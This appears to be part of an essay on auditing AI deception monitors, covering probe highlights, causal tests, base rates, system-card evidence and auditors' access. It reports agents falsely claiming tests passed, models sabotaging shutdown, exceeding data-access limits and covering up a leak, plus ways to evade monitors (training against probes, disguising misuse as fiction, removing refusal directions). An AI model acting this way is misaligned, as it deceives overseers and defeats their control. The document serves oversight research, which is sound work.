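The predictors and auditors in these experiments were language models. Studies with people mostly test highlights from ordinary text classifiers, and many measure whether readers like the highlights rather than whether they learn from them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), for example, five medical experts sorted research articles and rated how helpful they found the highlighted words.

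*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata et al., 2026) is more informative because it measured what people got right. Twelve participants read AI-written answers about fictional companies, and many of the answers contained deliberate errors. GPT-5 marked sentences that contradicted the source documents or had no support in them. Participants could open the documents and had five minutes to answer three questions about each text.

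| What participants saw | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One highlight color | 84.4% |
| A separate color for each type of error | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and written explanations | 86.9% |

Highlights clearly helped. Written explanations added no measurable benefit, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one. Participants still tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful. In an exploratory follow-up, accuracy was lower when the labels were deliberately swapped.

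GPT-5's labels were right for 96.5% of sentences, so the highlights were usually a good guide to where to look, and participants could check the documents themselves. Someone reviewing a toxicity flag can similarly read the highlighted words. But the quiz tested participants' knowledge of the documents, not whether they understood how GPT-5 detects errors or why the writing model made them.

Other research suggests that people rely too much on an assistant's conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked facts with help from an AI assistant, on cases where the assistant was unsure. Some kinds of help raised accuracy when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong. Showing raters only the evidence and search results raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. A flagged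 transcript with highlights combines a conclusion with evidence, so it could well produce the same overreliance, but this experiment didn't test that.

When asked which explanation they prefer, people can even choose one that isn't meant to describe the classifier. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 online shoppers two explanations of whether a product review was fake. One highlighted the words that contributed most to a classifier's decision. The other was a paragraph in which ChatGPT explained its own classification of the review, using clues that people say they look for.

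The paragraphs did better on understandability, satisfaction and trust. But the researchers had designed them to match how people reason, not to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. ChatGPT also classified every review in the study correctly, so the study didn't test whether a fluent paragraph would persuade readers to accept a wrong classification.

None of these experiments tests an explanation of an activation probe's flag. Researchers could do so by showing people or AI agents flagged conversations with the probe's highlights, random highlights or none, and asking them to predict whether each proposed edit would remove the flag and whether it would change the model's reply. They could then make the edits and check both predictions. If the highlights improved only predictions about the flag, they would explain the monitor but not the model. Comparing the probe's highlights with random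 ones would show whether the probe's choice of words mattered or whether any highlighting made participants read more carefully.

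## How an auditor should read the explanation of a flag

Suppose a coding agent ends a task with the message "I ran the full test suite and everything passes." A deception probe gives the message a score of 0.86, above its threshold of 0.80, and the software highlights "everything passes". An auditor has to decide what to write about the agent. (All the numbers for this flag are invented.)

The highlight could lead the auditor to make any of four claims, in rising order of strength.

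| Claim | Test that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on these words | Reword or delete them and recompute the score | The score hardly changes |
| The activations carry this information | Score matched transcripts that share the wording but differ in the property | The scores don't separate the two groups |
| The model used the information in this output | Change the activation along the probe's direction and sample the output again | The output changes no more than it does with a random direction |
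| The model acted for this reason | Remove the reason, keep the rest of the situation the same, and sample again | The behavior continues, or a rival explanation predicts the results equally well |

The software that produced the highlight has tested the claim about the score at most.

### Testing the claims on one flag

If the auditor changes "everything passes" to "two tests fail" and the score drops to 0.30, the flag depended on those words. If the score stays at 0.85, either the highlight is wrong or another part of the message is enough to trigger the flag.

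The auditor has to specify what information the activations should carry before testing whether they carry it. The probe's label is "deception", but its direction may only track confident reports of success. The auditor could collect 200 transcripts that end with the same sentence, 100 in which the agent ran the tests and 100 in which it didn't. An AUROC near 0.5 would count against the label, much as false alarms on sarcasm and actors' lines did for two deception probes. It wouldn't prove that the activations lack the information, because a different probe might find it. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from a probe's failure among the improper uses of probing. They also recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the control probe does almost as well, the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents.

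To test whether the agent used the information along the probe's direction, the auditor rewinds the transcript to just before the final message, removes that direction from the agent's activations and samples 100 new messages. Suppose the false report appears in 80 of 100 messages with no change, 45 of 100 with the direction removed, and 78 of 100 with a random change of the same size. The 35-point drop after removal is over five times its standard error of about 6 points, so it would be good evidence that the agent used that information.

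The removal might also have damaged the model in general. To check, Barez and colleagues calculate *specificity*, the effect on the target behavior divided by the total effect on that behavior and a set of control behaviors. If the removal lowers false reports by 35 points, refusals by 4 and correct code by 3, specificity is 35/42, or 0.83. If refusals and correct code each fall by 30 points instead, it is 35/95, or 0.37.

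They also describe *activation patching*, which swaps information instead of deleting it. The auditor takes a matched transcript in which the tests really passed, copies the part of its activation that lies along the probe's direction into the flagged transcript's activation, and checks whether the message changes as expected. A successful swap shows that changing this part alone can change the output. A failed swap, like a failed removal, is weaker evidence.

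To test a claim about why an agent acted, the auditor needs a specific reason and at least one alternative. For example, the agent may have falsely reported success to earn a good grade, or because it misread a confusing message from the test script. The auditor could tell the agent that an honest report of failure earns full credit and, in a separate test, make the script's message clearer. If false reports drop from 80% to 15% under the new credit rule but only to 78% with the clearer message, the grade is the better explanation. If the results are reversed, the agent probably misread the message.

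Gupta and colleagues describe a case, reported by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. The behavior looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found a rival explanation for much of it in ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

The position of the highlight also matters because a model writes from left to right, so its activation at "everything passes" can't have affected an earlier decision to skip the tests. Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers often read activations after the model has acted, and that representing a past deception could be very different from intending to deceive.

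### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues divide evidence about misaligned behavior into three levels:

- *Behavioral* evidence shows that a behavior occurs at some rate in a particular setting.
- *Functional* evidence shows that the behavior has a harmful effect, such as a user believing the agent's report and releasing broken code.
- *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behavior occurs, which takes interventions and tests of other explanations.

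The agent's message is behavioral evidence once the auditor has checked it against a record of the commands that ran. The highlight describes the monitor, so it isn't behavioral evidence about the agent. The claim that activations carry some information has no evidence level of its own. Claims about whether the model uses that information and claims about reasons both need causal-mechanistic evidence. "Functional" here refers to effects in the outside world, not to use inside the model.

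An auditor doesn't have to establish the levels in order. The cause in a causal-mechanistic claim can be an internal mechanism, a condition in the prompt, or a training signal. The experiment with the credit rule could therefore show why the agent made a false report without showing that the probe's direction was involved. The auditor would then have a good explanation of the behavior, but the highlight would have contributed only the initial suspicion.

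Gupta and colleagues think behavioral evidence can be enough to justify monitoring, further investigation or disclosure. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment, and causal-mechanistic evidence suits safety arguments that must hold in new conditions. As an example of causal-mechanistic evidence, they cite Arditi and colleagues, who removed a refusal direction from several open models. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal.

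### How likely a flag is to be right

Before explaining why the agent lied, the auditor should ask how likely it is that the agent lied. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a knowingly false report, and the monitor flags 60% of these transcripts and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it flags 60 of the 100 that contain a false report and 1,998 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 60 of the 2,058 flags, or 2.9%, are correct.

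Bayes' rule gives the effect of further evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | true flag) / P(evidence | false flag)

Before the auditor reads the explanation, the odds that a flag is true are 60 to 1,998, or about 0.03. A highlight that would look the same on true and false flags has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the share of true flags stays at 2.9%, however convincing the highlight looks.

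An independent check can do better. Suppose the auditor looks at a separate log of the commands that ran and finds no test run for 50% of true flags and 5% of false ones. A missing test run is then 10 times as likely for a true flag as for a false one.

| Flags | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 1,998 | 2.9% |
| Log shows no test run | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Log shows a test run | 30 | 1,898 | 1.6% |

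Even when the log shows no test run, an innocent explanation is over three times as likely as a knowing lie. For example, a script may have skipped the tests without notifying the agent. The auditor also can't dismiss flags that fail this check, because they include half of the true flags.

The ratio of 10 has to hold among flagged transcripts, and it may not if the tool shares the monitor's weaknesses. Suppose the auditor replaces the log with a model that describes activations, and this model mentions deception in 50% of bad transcripts and 5% of ordinary ones. But 1,000 of the false flags are short stories about liars, and the model also mentions deception in half of those. It then mentions deception in 30 true flags, 500 stories and about 50 other false flags, so a flag where it does so has only about a 5% chance of being true.

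### What an audit report should state

A reader of an audit report needs enough detail to see which of the four claims the evidence supports. For the coding agent, the entries might be these:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target of the explanation | The deception probe's score for the final message |
| Layer and position | Layer 40 of 80, at "everything passes" |
| Model whose activations the probe read | A March training snapshot of the agent, not the released version |
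| What the transcript alone shows | The agent reports passing tests, but no test output appears |
| What only the tool shows | A high deception score at "everything passes" |
| Interventions | Rewording the message cleared the flag; removing the direction cut false reports from 80% to 45%, compared with 78% for a random change |
| Expected error rates | 60% of bad transcripts caught, 2% false alarms, about 3% of flags true |

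Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from activation-reading tools in their CHIVE tests. They suggest separating what the transcript shows from what only the tools reveal. This would let readers see when a tool has merely repeated the transcript.

The report should also include interventions that failed and say how the auditor counted the behavior. On one set of identical replies, Gupta and colleagues got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% by changing only the judge model and whether scores exactly at the cutoff counted. An auditor who changed judges between the original and edited runs could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the edit. The report should also say whether the developer trained the model against the probe, because the model can learn to lower its score while continuing the behavior.

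### What system cards report

System cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, contain many explanations of this kind. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discloses several of the items above. It reports that the features came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, that the analyses used early versions of the model, and that it never used feature activity as a direct training signal.

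The company monitored training transcripts by recording the highest activity of features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if a feature reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

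A percentile threshold produces flags even if no transcript is bad. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set. With 20 unrelated features, 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of such transcripts would get at least one flag. The card's account of the method doesn't include the share of flags that turned out to be real problems, so readers can't do the calculation that gave 2.9% for the coding agent.

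The card's study of destructive actions has much better support, because it both steered the model and checked the result against transcripts without steering. Researchers cut real coding transcripts just before the model did something hard to reverse, such as overwriting another developer's work, and let it continue from there. Steering with directions for positive emotions such as calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for negative emotions or careful thinking had the opposite effects. In transcripts without steering, the positive-emotion directions tended to be more active before destructive actions.

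Other passages rely on weaker evidence. In one episode, the instructions prohibited the model from reading certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the exposure was accidental. That may be right, but inactive features are weak evidence, because the model could represent an intention in a way that those features miss. The card has better evidence that the model later covered up the leak, much of it from the transcript, where the model wrote that its confidence interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

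In the work described in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), a Claude-based investigator with a natural language autoencoder looked for places where the explanations of the model's activations differed from what it wrote or did in the transcript. According to the card, all the activations came from an early snapshot.

In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively "in my runs". It had no tool for running code, so the transcript alone shows that the report was false. The autoencoder's explanations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which is some evidence that the activations also carried this information. The card calls this "fabrication awareness", which is a stronger claim. Researchers could let the model run a real simulation with a tool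 and check whether the explanations at the same words change.

The same card lists cases where the model reasons at length about a harmful action it has apparently already decided to take. This is a claim about what causes the action, but the section reports no intervention to support it. A direct test would be to replace the model's reasoning with an argument against the action. If the model usually took the action anyway, the claim would be much more convincing.

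A card that reports an intervention may still leave a rival explanation open. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes that model's card on an experiment in which researchers weakened the model's internal representations of being in a test. The model then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often. One explanation is that it may behave worse when it believes a situation is real. But the card also suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it might also wonder about tests in real use. The blogger comments that this shouldn't be very hard to test.

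Checking a claim about activations usually takes more access than checking a benchmark score, and outsiders can't always check even the scores. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, reports that outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Some depend on internal testing systems or on settings unavailable through public interfaces. The analysts found similar problems in cards from OpenAI and Google, and they rated Anthropic ahead of both on comparisons with competitors and on disclosing contaminated test data.

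### When a highlight is enough

A monitor can work as an alarm without any causal account of what it detects, so one could reasonably object that these requirements are too strict for a highlight that takes little compute to produce.

Explanations that take little compute, such as highlighted words, can also help sort flags if they differ between true and false ones. Suppose words that suggest fiction or a quiz dominate the highlights in 60% of false flags and 10% of true ones. Setting those flags aside leaves 54 true flags and 799 false ones. The share of flags that are true rises from 2.9% to 6.3%, and reviewers have less than half as many transcripts to read. They would miss six bad transcripts, and probably more once people learned to disguise misuse as fiction. Highlights can also help repair a monitor that reacts to the wrong words.

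Causal tests are often impractical at this scale. Sampling 100 replies under three conditions for all 2,058 flags would take 617,400 runs, many of them long agent sessions. Barez and colleagues say that fully evaluating an interpretability method may be too expensive in large studies. Karvonen and colleagues add that a change that isolates the suspected cause is often difficult to design.

Waiting for better evidence can be dangerous as well. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that calling for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They agree that preliminary evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They reply that people can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled.

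The objection is right about sorting flags and repairing monitors, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. It is much weaker for a report that attributes a motive to a model, since readers may use the report to decide whether to release the model. Auditors also need to attribute motives for only a few flags, and testing 20 flags in the same way would take 6,000 runs.

### What outside auditors need access to

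Anyone who can submit edited transcripts to the monitor and see its scores can test whether a flag depends on particular words. The same access is enough to score matched transcripts, but training a new probe requires the activations themselves. Testing use requires the ability to change activations and sample the resulting outputs. Testing the model's reasons can require less, because an auditor may only need to edit the prompt and tools and sample again. All of these tests require the snapshot that produced the flagged activations, which may not be the released model. Estimating the share of true flags also requires a random sample of transcripts, including some that the monitor didn't flag.

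Outside auditors rarely have all of this. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* reports that they often get only *black-box* access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access, which includes activations and weights, is highly limited and at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild (2026)* notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see real-world behavior that controlled tests miss.

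Companies have legitimate security reasons to limit access to their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* warns that evaluators who have access to a model's activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. It suggests reducing this risk by having evaluators work on site or use an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the developer's servers.

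Such an interface could support most of the tests described here. The auditor would submit a transcript, a layer, a direction and the size of a change, and would get back the monitor's score and sampled replies with and without the change. The auditor should be able to choose the control directions, because a company could otherwise select controls that made its result look stronger. Reproducing a few of the company's published figures would help confirm that the interface runs the right snapshot.

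These arrangements are becoming more urgent in the United States. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments that Stan lists mentions access to activations. An auditor who receives only transcripts and highlights chosen by the company could check whether the company's conclusions go beyond that evidence, but couldn't run the tests needed to settle whether they are true.
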